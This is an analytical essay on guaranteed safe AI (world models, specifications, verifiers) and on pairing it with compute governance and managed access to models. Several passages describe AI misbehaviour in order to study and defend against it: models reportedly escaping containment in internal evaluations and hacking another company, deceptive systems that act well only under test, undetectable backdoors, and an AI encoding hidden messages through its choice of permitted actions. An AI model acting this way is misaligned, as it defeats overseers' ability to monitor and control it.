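# Compute governance and managed access alongside guaranteed safe AI

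## Safety guarantees, computing power and access to models

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research programmes that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, such as a proof that a system stays within set limits or an upper bound on the probability that it causes harm. Compute governance covers the computing power ("compute") that AI developers need. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, defines it as the rules and policies for overseeing access to advanced computing resources and their use. Under managed access, a developer or a government gives different users different rights to a finished model, checks who they are, monitors what they do and can withdraw their access. Several researchers propose combining these measures, because a guarantee for one system does not stop anyone from building or running another without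 one.

### The definition

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Under their Definition 3.1, a system qualifies as guaranteed safe AI if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components together. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable or how probable a harmful effect is allowed to be. A verifier checks the system against the specification within the world model and issues a certificate, which is evidence that others can check.

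The definition sets a condition for each component. The specification should encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model must cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and where feasible it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes. The verifier must provide a proof, a probability bound or something comparable, which ordinary testing does not. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ad-hoc tests at level 1. They place strong guarantees at level 8 and above, where the tester can at least state how much of the system's range of behaviour remains unexamined.

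The definition does not restrict how the developer makes the system. A neural network that nobody can interpret qualifies if the verifier can establish that the network, or each of its outputs, meets the specification. The "gatekeeper" in the Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is based on checking outputs one at a time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups similar work under "guaranteed safety by design" and includes methods for turning what a network has learned into verified code.

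### A controller for a power grid

A power grid makes a good small example, since engineers can write down much of what matters. Balancing a grid is also expensive, and ARIA (2024) put the cost for Britain over 2022/3 at £7 billion. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one verification tool, reports that learned controllers already appear in power-system regulation.

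Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to set the output of every generator every five minutes. The world model contains the equations for how power flows through the lines, the range of possible demand, the errors in the wind forecast and the ways a line can fail. Nobody has a well-founded probability for some of these, so the model gives a set of probability distributions instead of one. The specification requires every voltage to stay between two limits and every current to stay below what the line can safely carry, and it allows, say, a one-in-a-million chance of a breach on any given day.

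In the notation of *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a verifier has to show that f(x) ∈ F for all x ∈ X. Here x is a situation on the grid, f(x) is the network's output of generator settings, F is the set of settings that stay within every limit, and X contains every situation the operator wants covered. Testing many values of x is not enough, because the verifier has to cover all of them. To do this, it can use the margin by which the network's output stays within a limit, which is negative when the limit is breached. The verifier computes a simpler function L(x) that never exceeds this margin. If the smallest value of L across X is zero or more, the limit holds for every situation in X. If the smallest value is negative, the network may or may not break the limit, but the operator still learns how large a breach could be at most.

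Showing that a grid stays stable over time requires a different kind of evidence. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, concedes that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may not be achievable. She proposes training a second object to serve as the certificate. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the grid a number, a little like stored energy, that must fall as the grid settles. Finding such a function can take an enormous search, but checking one takes far less work, so an untrusted AI system can search for the function and a small, trusted program can check it.

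Exact verification methods mostly handle moderately sized networks and linear constraints. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* treats this as a serious obstacle, because realistic power system models are large and nonlinear.

### What the guarantee is relative to

In the formal definition, the specification is a function ψ(π, m). It takes the system's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) and the world model m, and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a day without a breach. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range, in this example above 0.999999. Because the world model is an input to the function, a different m can give a different number for the same policy.

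A short calculation from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much a safety guarantee can depend on the accuracy of the world model. If a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The grid controller acts 288 times a day. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 97 per cent for a day but roughly 0.003 per cent for a year, which has 105,120 steps. The true figure could be far higher, since an error in the model need not cause a breach, but the proof does not guarantee a higher one. To raise the lower bound for the year to about 99 per cent, the operator would need a model that errs no more than once in ten million steps.

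In response to the objection that the world is too complicated for any such model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that a regulator can dispute them. This seems right, but someone still has to estimate ε from outside the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup when observations stop fitting the model. A grid needs the backup because the operator cannot simply switch the controller off.

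The specification can fail too, even if the model is perfect. A controller that disconnected a town whenever demand rose would keep voltages and currents within bounds, so it would satisfy a specification that mentions only those. Grid engineers would spot the omission and add a clause about keeping customers supplied. It is much harder to write down what it means for a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Measurable stand-ins for harm may track actual harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for them.

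The certificate also applies to only one system. As Ammann points out, a regulator or customer who did not carry out the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system they are dealing with. A few hours of further training can produce a different network that the old certificate does not cover.

### From chips to copies

Further training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts with weights that do nothing useful and adjusts them using a vast quantity of data. Developers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. FLOP here is a total, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need over 3,000 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.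 Twenty thousand of these chips, running at full speed, would need about 58 days.

Running a trained model, called inference, doesn't change its weights. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that one copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, compared with tens of thousands for a training run. But ITU notes that inference takes up most of the world's AI compute, because popular models answer millions of requests a day. So a rule about large quantities of compute will cover a big training run or a service with many users, but will probably miss one person running one copy.

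At each stage from chip manufacture to end use, a different party can stop an AI system or set conditions on it.

| Step | Who can stop it or set conditions | How |
|---|---|---|
| Making and selling chips | Chip designer, fabricator, exporting state | Refuse the sale or require a licence |
| Renting out computing power | Cloud provider, regulator | Check the customer, close the account |
| Training run | Developer, cloud provider, regulator | Halt the run or make it conditional on safety measures |
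| Use inside the developer's company | Developer, regulator with legal powers | Restrict which staff and which AI agents may use the model, and for what |
| Release through the developer's own servers | Developer, regulator | Vet, limit or suspend users |
| Copies of the weights elsewhere | Developer beforehand; afterwards only whoever controls the chips that a copy runs on | Withhold and protect the weights; later, deny the copy computing power |

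The early steps are the easiest to control. Economists call a good excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for the next. Chips are both, because they are physical objects that can't be downloaded. They also come from very few suppliers. In 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced. A shortage of chips can hold back even a highly skilled developer. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000.

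US export law now covers several of these early steps. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule effective on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips bound for certain data centres and for transfers by fabricators whose designers lack approved or authorised status. The rule also covers "remote access", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting them. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that export controls did not apply to providing computing capacity as a service. Under the new rule, a foreign data centre may need authorisation for chips it installed long ago if it starts renting them to certain customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

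The same rule removes an export control on model weights. The control required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Commerce Department had already announced that it would not enforce the earlier rule that contained this control.

After training a model, a developer usually starts using it internally before anyone outside can, so harm can begin before release. Sastry and colleagues warned that a model used inside the company might more easily reach private code, including its own weights. In July 2026, Transformer reported, OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A regulator that acts only when a product goes on sale would act too late in such a case. The Frontier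 Act, a bill introduced that month by two members of the US House of Representatives, would let the government suspend development as well as deployment if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Developers release models in two main ways. With closed weights, the developer keeps the model files on machines it controls and lets users send requests, so it can refuse a request or block a user. With open weights, it publishes the files, and anyone with enough hardware can run them. Recipients can also retrain the model cheaply, including in ways that make it less safe. The developer cannot recall the files. Sastry and colleagues compare this with the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

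Closed weights can also leak through hacking or an insider. Even without stealing the files, a company can partly copy a model through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. US officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this to American models. It is unclear how much developers gain from distillation. Transformer notes that nobody outside knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

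### Three separate questions

Guaranteed safe AI addresses whether a given system is safe, always relative to a world model and a specification. Controls on chips and training runs address who may build such a system. Managed access addresses who may run it, but only while the weights stay closed. After that, the only remaining control is over the chips used for inference. Some proposals would have the chips themselves check for permission.

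Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. A company may hold every licence it needs and still train a dangerous model, since a FLOP count measures the size of a training run and only roughly indicates what the model can do. Similarly, the grid controller may have a sound certificate for the control room it was built for, but someone who wants to cause a blackout could obtain its weights, retrain them and connect the result to a different network. The original proof would still hold for the original controller on the original grid, but it would not cover the retrained one on the new network.

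Dalrymple and colleagues describe AI safety as both a technical and a societal problem, and they accept that technical solutions are not enough if the world does not adopt them. Their paper concentrates on the technical part. It refers readers to other work on the political part, including that of Sastry and colleagues on computing power.

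## Why a safety guarantee may need controls on who can build and run AI

The case for adding controls on compute and access starts from the concession by Dalrymple and colleagues that technical solutions are not enough without worldwide adoption. It has five premises:

1. A guarantee covers only the system that the verifier checked.
2. Systems without a guarantee can harm everybody, including people who use only guaranteed ones.
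3. Some people will build or run such systems anyway, because guarantees cost time, money or performance.
4. Controls on compute and access can stop many of these people at an acceptable cost.
5. Controls alone cannot show which systems are safe enough to permit, and a guarantee can.

The first four arguments are reasons for anyone who relies on guarantees to want controls as well, while the fifth is a reason for a regulator who already has controls to want guarantees. All five are open to dispute, some much more than others.

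### A guarantee covers one system

Ammann requires confirmation that a proof applies to the system at hand, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay critical of the whole approach, shows how hard that can be. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check the logic of a proof that it cannot make a harmful sequence, but it is much harder to check that the machine delivered has the same wiring as the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoor. If the product is a chatbot on someone else's servers, the user can't inspect anything. The essay concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspections, which leading AI companies are unlikely to accept. So even if every developer claimed to have a guarantee, someone would need the authority to inspect their systems.

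Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, suggest covering many systems at once by building chips that run only "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Every program on such a chip would have a guarantee, whoever wrote it. However, chip makers would have to build all powerful chips this way. Tegmark and Omohundro would require this, so their solution to the first premise is itself a control on compute.

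### Harm from systems without a guarantee

Tegmark and Omohundro worry about open models and malicious users. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, the weights leaked within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", whose stated goal was to destroy humanity. Chaos-GPT evidently failed, but neither Meta nor the other model's developer could recall its model.

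Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model competition over technologies whose benefits are private but whose risks are widely shared. Economists call such risks to outsiders externalities. Under these conditions, someone who runs a dangerous system has too little reason to stop, even if they mean no harm. Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, places the harms that identifiable people cause on a spectrum from pure accident to clear intent, and also allows for harm from complex systemic effects.

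Guaranteeing the safety of most AI systems might not be enough if a few remain unsafe. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* considers unsafe AI that makes an investment ten times as productive. Over a decade, the investors' share of the world's influence would grow between 30-fold and 1,000-fold, depending on whether the comparison is with average economic growth or with the returns on other investments. At the lower figure, investors who began with 0.1 per cent of the world's influence would end with about 3 per cent. The tenfold advantage is an assumption, and Arbital notes that a strong social response could stop the process.

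Hardened infrastructure might make the second premise false. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it from drones and spreads its message with automated accounts. They would put a barrier at every stage:

- the design software refuses to produce anything without a proof that it is safe for humans;
- data centres refuse to run uncertified programs;
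- chip factories refuse to sell chips that lack safety checks;
- DNA synthesisers and drones refuse to operate without a proof of safety;
- media platforms refuse posts from accounts that cannot prove a human is behind them.

An attack fails if any of its essential stages fails, so no single barrier has to be perfect. ARIA has turned to societal resilience with a similar hope.

But the barriers at the data centre and the chip factory are controls on compute, so a society that relied on them would already have accepted much of the argument. The biological barriers are difficult for another reason. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that precisely predicting a new virus's effects on a person would require simulating a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 simulated minutes. A critic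 of the essay replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed a narrower goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems far more achievable, but it would not stop a pathogen nobody had thought to list.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is pessimistic about defence in general and expects some technologies, including biological weapons, to be much easier to use in an attack than to defend against. Hardening probably weakens the second premise most for cyberattacks, where engineers can replace vulnerable software with verified software. It weakens the premise much less for engineered disease.

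### Why some developers would go without one

Dalrymple and colleagues call the extra cost of safety a "safety tax", and it gives developers an incentive to skip safety measures. Competition strengthens this incentive. If one company spends a year building a world model and its rival doesn't, the rival releases its product first. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the resulting scenario, in which all parties race ahead for fear of losing an advantage and everyone faces more risk.

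Nobody knows how much performance would be lost by replacing general AI with verified software. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library argues that the replacement would be "uncompetitive". He doubts that explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro expected no loss of performance. They argue that neural networks have an advantage in learning, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary verified code can run it just as efficiently. They admit that an AI system might need human-level intelligence before it could convert everything it knows into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

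Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume that it is safe, and as AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. These definitions are very strict, and the result hardly affects a narrow system such as the grid controller. But it gives some reason to expect that a safety guarantee will reduce performance most in the most general systems.

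Dalrymple and colleagues expect the tax to fall. A developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new system, but can reuse a specification and a verification method. If developing these costs 100 units and each check costs one, the first guarantee costs 101 units, but the average over 50 systems is three. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in one year. When AI systems had to generate formally verified code themselves, they succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

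These figures are for software, where a programmer can often state the required behaviour exactly, and they may not apply to modelling a power grid or a patient. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* finds good evidence that AI helps with proofs, but much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling the world or collecting the necessary data. Reuse also doesn't settle who will pay to develop a specification in the first place, because a company that develops and publishes one bears the whole cost while its competitors get it free.

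Customers may demand safety guarantees even if no law requires them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that in some high-stakes fields the use of AI lags decades behind invention, largely because of safety. It gives the example of a sepsis prediction tool that seemed highly accurate when the health-software company Epic validated it internally, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that has experienced such a failure has a good commercial reason to pay for a guarantee.

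*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states seeking military superiority deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind is not very capable, the state that is behind does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The result differs for highly hostile rivals.

If a safety guarantee cost less, many developers who want to be safe but can't afford one would adopt it. But someone who wants to cause the harm that the guarantee rules out would not adopt it even if it were free. So the third premise probably holds even if verification becomes cheap, though fewer people would go without the guarantee.

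### What controls can stop, and at what price

Imperfect controls could satisfy the fourth premise. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes a hard limit on the computation behind any AI output, initially 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. It argues that enforcement would be fairly cheap, since only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate in checking compliance. Overseers could rely on usage measurements without seeing a developer's data or models.

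The proposal also lists drawbacks. As chips get faster, the limit would apply to smaller clusters and eventually to single chips. Better algorithms might force governments to lower the limit, or might make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. Sastry and colleagues also warn of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial information and the concentration of power. To limit these harms, they recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, and using compute controls only for risks that justify action in advance. However, the exemption could miss narrow models that need little compute but still have dangerous capabilities, which Sastry and colleagues also warn about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hardware mechanisms cannot monitor for every kind of threat.

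Evasion, theft and better algorithms, among other things, weaken controls, but imperfect controls can still delay dangerous systems. If someone tries to build such a system once a year and controls stop nine attempts in ten, the first success comes in the tenth year on average, and there is a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. A decade's delay is valuable if researchers use it to develop guarantees or defences, but otherwise the controls have mostly postponed the problem.

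Whether the controls are worth their drawbacks depends partly on what they prevent. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the cost of provably safe infrastructure with a world economy of $105 trillion in 2023, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. This is a persuasive argument for spending the money, but it doesn't address the concentration of power. An office that decides who may train AI systems could favour incumbents or serve the government of the day. Leaving companies unregulated carries a similar danger. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that technical safety work will not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its government.

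Other forms of coordination might achieve the same end with fewer drawbacks. In Stafford and Trager's model, the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the agreement because it benefits from doing so. But if being first brings very large rewards, this works only when the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range. Arbital lists coordination among researchers to develop and distribute safe AI, international restrictions on unsafe AI, and a single safety-conscious project that stays well ahead. A pact or a leading project may slow other large projects, but neither takes a model away from someone who already has its weights.

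### Who decides what is safe enough

A control needs a rule for deciding who may build or run AI, and a FLOP count is too rough to be that rule. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a medicine. Companies do this mainly with clinical trials, which are tests, so the comparison raises the question of why tests would not be enough for AI.

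Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of what tests miss. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated in detail for several months before release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard for testers to detect without knowing the trigger. A deceptive system might recognise the test environment and behave well only there.

Very small probabilities are also hard to confirm by observation. If a system shows no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing by observation alone that a system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year would therefore take about three million years of operation without a catastrophe, added up across all copies of the system.

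Tests provide stronger evidence when engineers combine them with knowledge of how a system works. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, which calculate the failure rate of a whole system from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a dangerous output has to pass two filters, and each filter misses at most one in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both miss at most one in a million. Testers can measure a rate of one in a thousand, but independence is much harder to show, since an attacker who finds a way past one filter may get past the other with the same trick.

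Liability could set the standard without any official judging the system in advance. Keep the Future Human proposes strict liability, which applies even without fault, for systems that are highly capable, autonomous and general. A developer could avoid it by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has sufficient guarantees of safety and control. The proposal treats liability as a fast measure to use while governments prepare regulation, because compensation is a poor way to prevent large-scale harm. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Later, the proposal would require licences in tiers. In the lowest tier, a developer would only notify the regulator. In the highest, it would need quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before starting development. This combination of licences and guarantees is essentially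 what the five premises support.

For now, no developer could meet the top requirement for a frontier model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how such systems behave. Some of this difficulty may be permanent. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) represents an AI system's behaviour as a string of bits and measures its complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any fixed verifier that never certifies a false claim has a complexity limit, above which it cannot certify behaviour that complies with the policy, however much computing power it has.

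This result means that a regulator who insists on certificates from one fixed verifier would turn away some safe systems, and developers would have a reason to build simpler ones. It does not mean that unsafe systems would get certificates. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* has a more basic objection: a guarantee only moves the problem into the world model. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The fifth premise is right that controls need a standard from somewhere, but its claim that guarantees can supply one for the general systems that cause the most concern is much weaker.

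### An invented example with 20 developers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 developers each run one powerful system. Each system has a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year without a guarantee, and a 0.000001 chance with one. Nineteen of the developers are willing to adopt a guarantee if one exists, and the twentieth refuses. Controls stop the twentieth developer 90 per cent of the time and let the others carry on.

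| Measures | Calculation | Summed yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 × 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Guarantees only | 19 × 0.000001 + 0.001 | 0.00102 |
| Controls only | 19 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.0191 |
| Both | 19 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.000119 |

Guarantees alone remove about 95 per cent of the risk, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the outsider. Adding controls removes 88 per cent of that remaining risk. Controls alone remove very little of the risk, because 19 dangerous systems are still running.

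In absolute terms, neither measure makes the other more effective, although these percentages make it look as if they do. Guarantees lower the summed risk by 0.018981 with or without controls, and controls lower it by 0.0009 with or without guarantees. Their effects add up because the measures affect different developers. The two measures are therefore neither what economists call complements, where having one makes the other more valuable, nor substitutes, where having one makes the other less valuable.

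Controls and guarantees become complements if controls lead more developers to adopt guarantees. If guarantees are expensive and only five developers adopt one voluntarily, guarantees alone leave a risk of about 0.015. If a government then makes a guarantee a condition of buying advanced chips, and 14 more developers adopt one, the total risk falls to 0.000119, as before. Guarantees remove about 0.019 of risk with controls in place, compared with 0.005 without them. Most of the benefit comes from changing what ordinary developers do, and a small part comes from stopping the outsider. Careful developers also no longer have to fear competitors that save money by skipping the guarantee.

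Guarantees may also help controls work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that all parties will be able to check safety certificates even if they have little trust in one another, and they note that this kind of verification helped make several nuclear treaties possible. However, it is hard to match a certificate to a particular machine, which limits this benefit.

If the controls apply to everyone, controls and guarantees become substitutes. Suppose a government bans all 20 systems and the ban works 90 per cent of the time. The summed risk is 0.002 without guarantees. If the 19 willing developers have guarantees, the risk falls to about 0.0001, so the guarantees remove only a tenth as much risk as they would without the ban. They would then be useful mainly for showing which systems the government could allow again.

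Different numbers would change the priorities. If the world models are worse than expected and a guaranteed system actually has a 0.0001 chance of causing a catastrophe, guarantees and controls together leave a total risk of 0.002, 95 per cent of it from certified systems. If the outsider is malicious and has a 0.02 chance of causing a catastrophe, guarantees alone also leave a total risk of 0.02, and controls become more urgent than guarantees.

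### When a promised guarantee becomes an excuse

All of these figures assume that the guarantees exist. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, Tamlyn Hunt argues that the hope of a future solution lets companies keep building more powerful systems. He believes that researchers will only ever find probabilistic solutions and that a superintelligent system would exploit any gap, so he wants a global pause on frontier development. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes the drive for more powerful AI as resting on an implicit promise that the systems will stay controllable.

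In the invented example, developers who continue while waiting for a guarantee leave the risk at 0.02 a year, ten times the risk under the leaky ban. But this is a reason to oppose research on guarantees only if a ban would otherwise have happened. If companies would have continued anyway, the research does little harm and may eventually help. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that nobody can judge whether technical AI research helps or harms humanity without a model of how people will use it. Hunt's objection also depends on such a model, and he gives little evidence that companies would stop if they lost hope of a technical solution.

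Some researchers would use controls to halt AI development until there is enough assurance of safety. The MIRI team wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work whenever they decide to. The team would then favour a worldwide halt on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. Reaching that point might take decades. Proposals of this kind usually rely on an international treaty.

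Supporters of a halt do not necessarily want a mathematical proof before it ends. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* rejects that demand as probably impossible to meet and not worth the effort. Its example is the "rowhammer" attack, in which a program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell and so disturbs the protected one electrically. A proof based on the circuit diagram could show that the program cannot alter the protected cell, even though it can on the real chip. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that a proof depends on its world model, so the two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest. They disagree more about timing: Keep the Future Human would let less dangerous systems continue under licence while prohibiting superintelligence, whereas the MIRI team would stop all frontier work. Someone would then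 still have to decide which evidence justified restarting it.

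## What can be guaranteed about AI systems today

The less developers can guarantee about an AI system itself, the more safety depends on controls on compute and access. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, works well on ordinary software but hardly at all on the open-ended behaviour of a general-purpose model. Its effectiveness is somewhere in between for neural networks that control a physical system and for single actions that a gatekeeper checks before they take effect.

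### Ordinary software

A program follows exact rules, so a proof about it doesn't need to model the weather or people. The standard example of a verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). DARPA, the US defence research agency, had red teams attack vehicles running verified components such as seL4, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood the attacks.

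The main obstacle has been the labor required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4 took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals. If effort grew only in proportion to size, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, but ARIA notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly. Meanwhile, AI systems write unverified code very quickly. Ammann cites Claude Opus 4.6, which rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

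AI can also write the proofs. In a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, the strongest recent result that ARIA's call cites, off-the-shelf language models wrote verified code with success rates of 27 to 82 per cent. The benchmark supplied the formal specifications, 12,504 in total. The developer of a real product has to write the specification too, and the proof does not cover anything the specification leaves out.

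A proof about source code also doesn't cover the layers underneath. A compiler can introduce a bug when translating the code, and a chip can leak secrets through its physical behaviour. Extending the proof to the processor is difficult because manufacturers typically specify a processor's behaviour only in prose documents that run to hundreds of pages and contain ambiguities. Many attackers also don't need a software flaw. According to ARIA's call, 30 to 40 per cent of cyberattack costs do not depend on phishing, other manipulation of people or compromised suppliers, so perfect software would leave most of the cost in place.

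### Neural networks that control machines

Verifiers can already bound the output of a moderately sized neural network for every input in a given range. To show that a power grid or a robot stays safe, they also need a model of how it responds. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) considers methods that build verification into training. Each has at least one serious limitation: it needs an accurate model of everything that affects safety, it needs to know the system's full dynamics, or it does not scale to large problems.

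Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor. It finds a shortcut, which its learned world model predicts is safe. The model has no data about the forklifts that use the shortcut, so a proof based on it could certify a route that leads to a collision. Delgrange wants the robot to keep estimating how reliable its model is in each area, and to treat the shortcut as uncertified until it has enough data.

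A method called safe policy improvement works on a similar principle. It keeps every world model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. This is a strong condition, but the method needs a lot of data and has worked mainly on small problems. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own.

A model can be useful even if it isn't accurate enough to certify. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, from early 2025, describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most people, but Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error bound.

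A more convincing result would be a learned controller for a complex system, with a proven safety bound and better performance than uncertified controllers. ARIA planned to produce one, initially in simulation, but cancelled that part of its programme.

### Checking one action at a time

In a comment on Ammann's reply to the critics, Omohundro agrees that verifying an entire transformer, the type of network behind large language models, is unlikely to be practical. He would leave the model unverified and put a gatekeeper between it and the world. The model would have to submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper would check the proof, which takes little computation, and block the action if the proof fails.

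For a DNA synthesiser, Omohundro would have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences. The gatekeeper would then only need to check each request against the list, not predict what a sequence does to the human body. Unlike a list of forbidden sequences, this list would stop a pathogen that nobody had thought of, but it would also stop legitimate research on new sequences until the board approved them.

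A permitted action could still contain a hidden message. Suppose 1,024 generator settings all satisfy the specification for a power grid. An AI system that chooses one of them every five minutes could send an accomplice ten bits each time, or 2,880 bits a day. Ammann would close this channel by requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, the gatekeeper could instead limit how much information the choice can carry.

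All of this assumes that every action passes through the gatekeeper. An engineer can wire a power grid so that the AI system can reach the generators only through it, but anyone who has the weights of a general-purpose model can run it without a gatekeeper. There is also little evidence that gatekeepers work in practice. In the comments on Ammann's article, a defender of the approach conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

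### General-purpose models

Even supporters of guaranteed safe AI do not claim to have a guarantee for a general-purpose model. Ammann writes that the approach does not seek guarantees about large AI models themselves. She does not consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because safety cannot be formally specified in a domain as open as natural language.

Developers have to rely on tests, which cannot cover every prompt. ARIA's 2024 programme thesis points out that users can also build software that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its answers back to it. The number of possible arrangements of this kind grows even faster than the number of possible prompts, so a model that passes every test may still behave dangerously in an arrangement that nobody tried.

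### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that gatekeepers could make powerful AI usable in critical settings. Frontier models would help experts write world models and specifications, and would search for proofs. Developers would also retrain a powerful model into a network that was easier to verify. By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted an organisation to be using such a system in production.

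Dalrymple, then the programme's director, hoped that this would change how countries viewed cooperation on AI. In his simplified model, their willingness to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems depends on how long they must do so and how much economic value they get in the meantime. He put their current expectations at 30 years and 3 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. A successful programme might change these to 13 years and 6 per cent, which would make cooperation rational for each country if the others also cooperated. These figures were assumptions, and a demonstration on one power grid would have been only indirect evidence for them.

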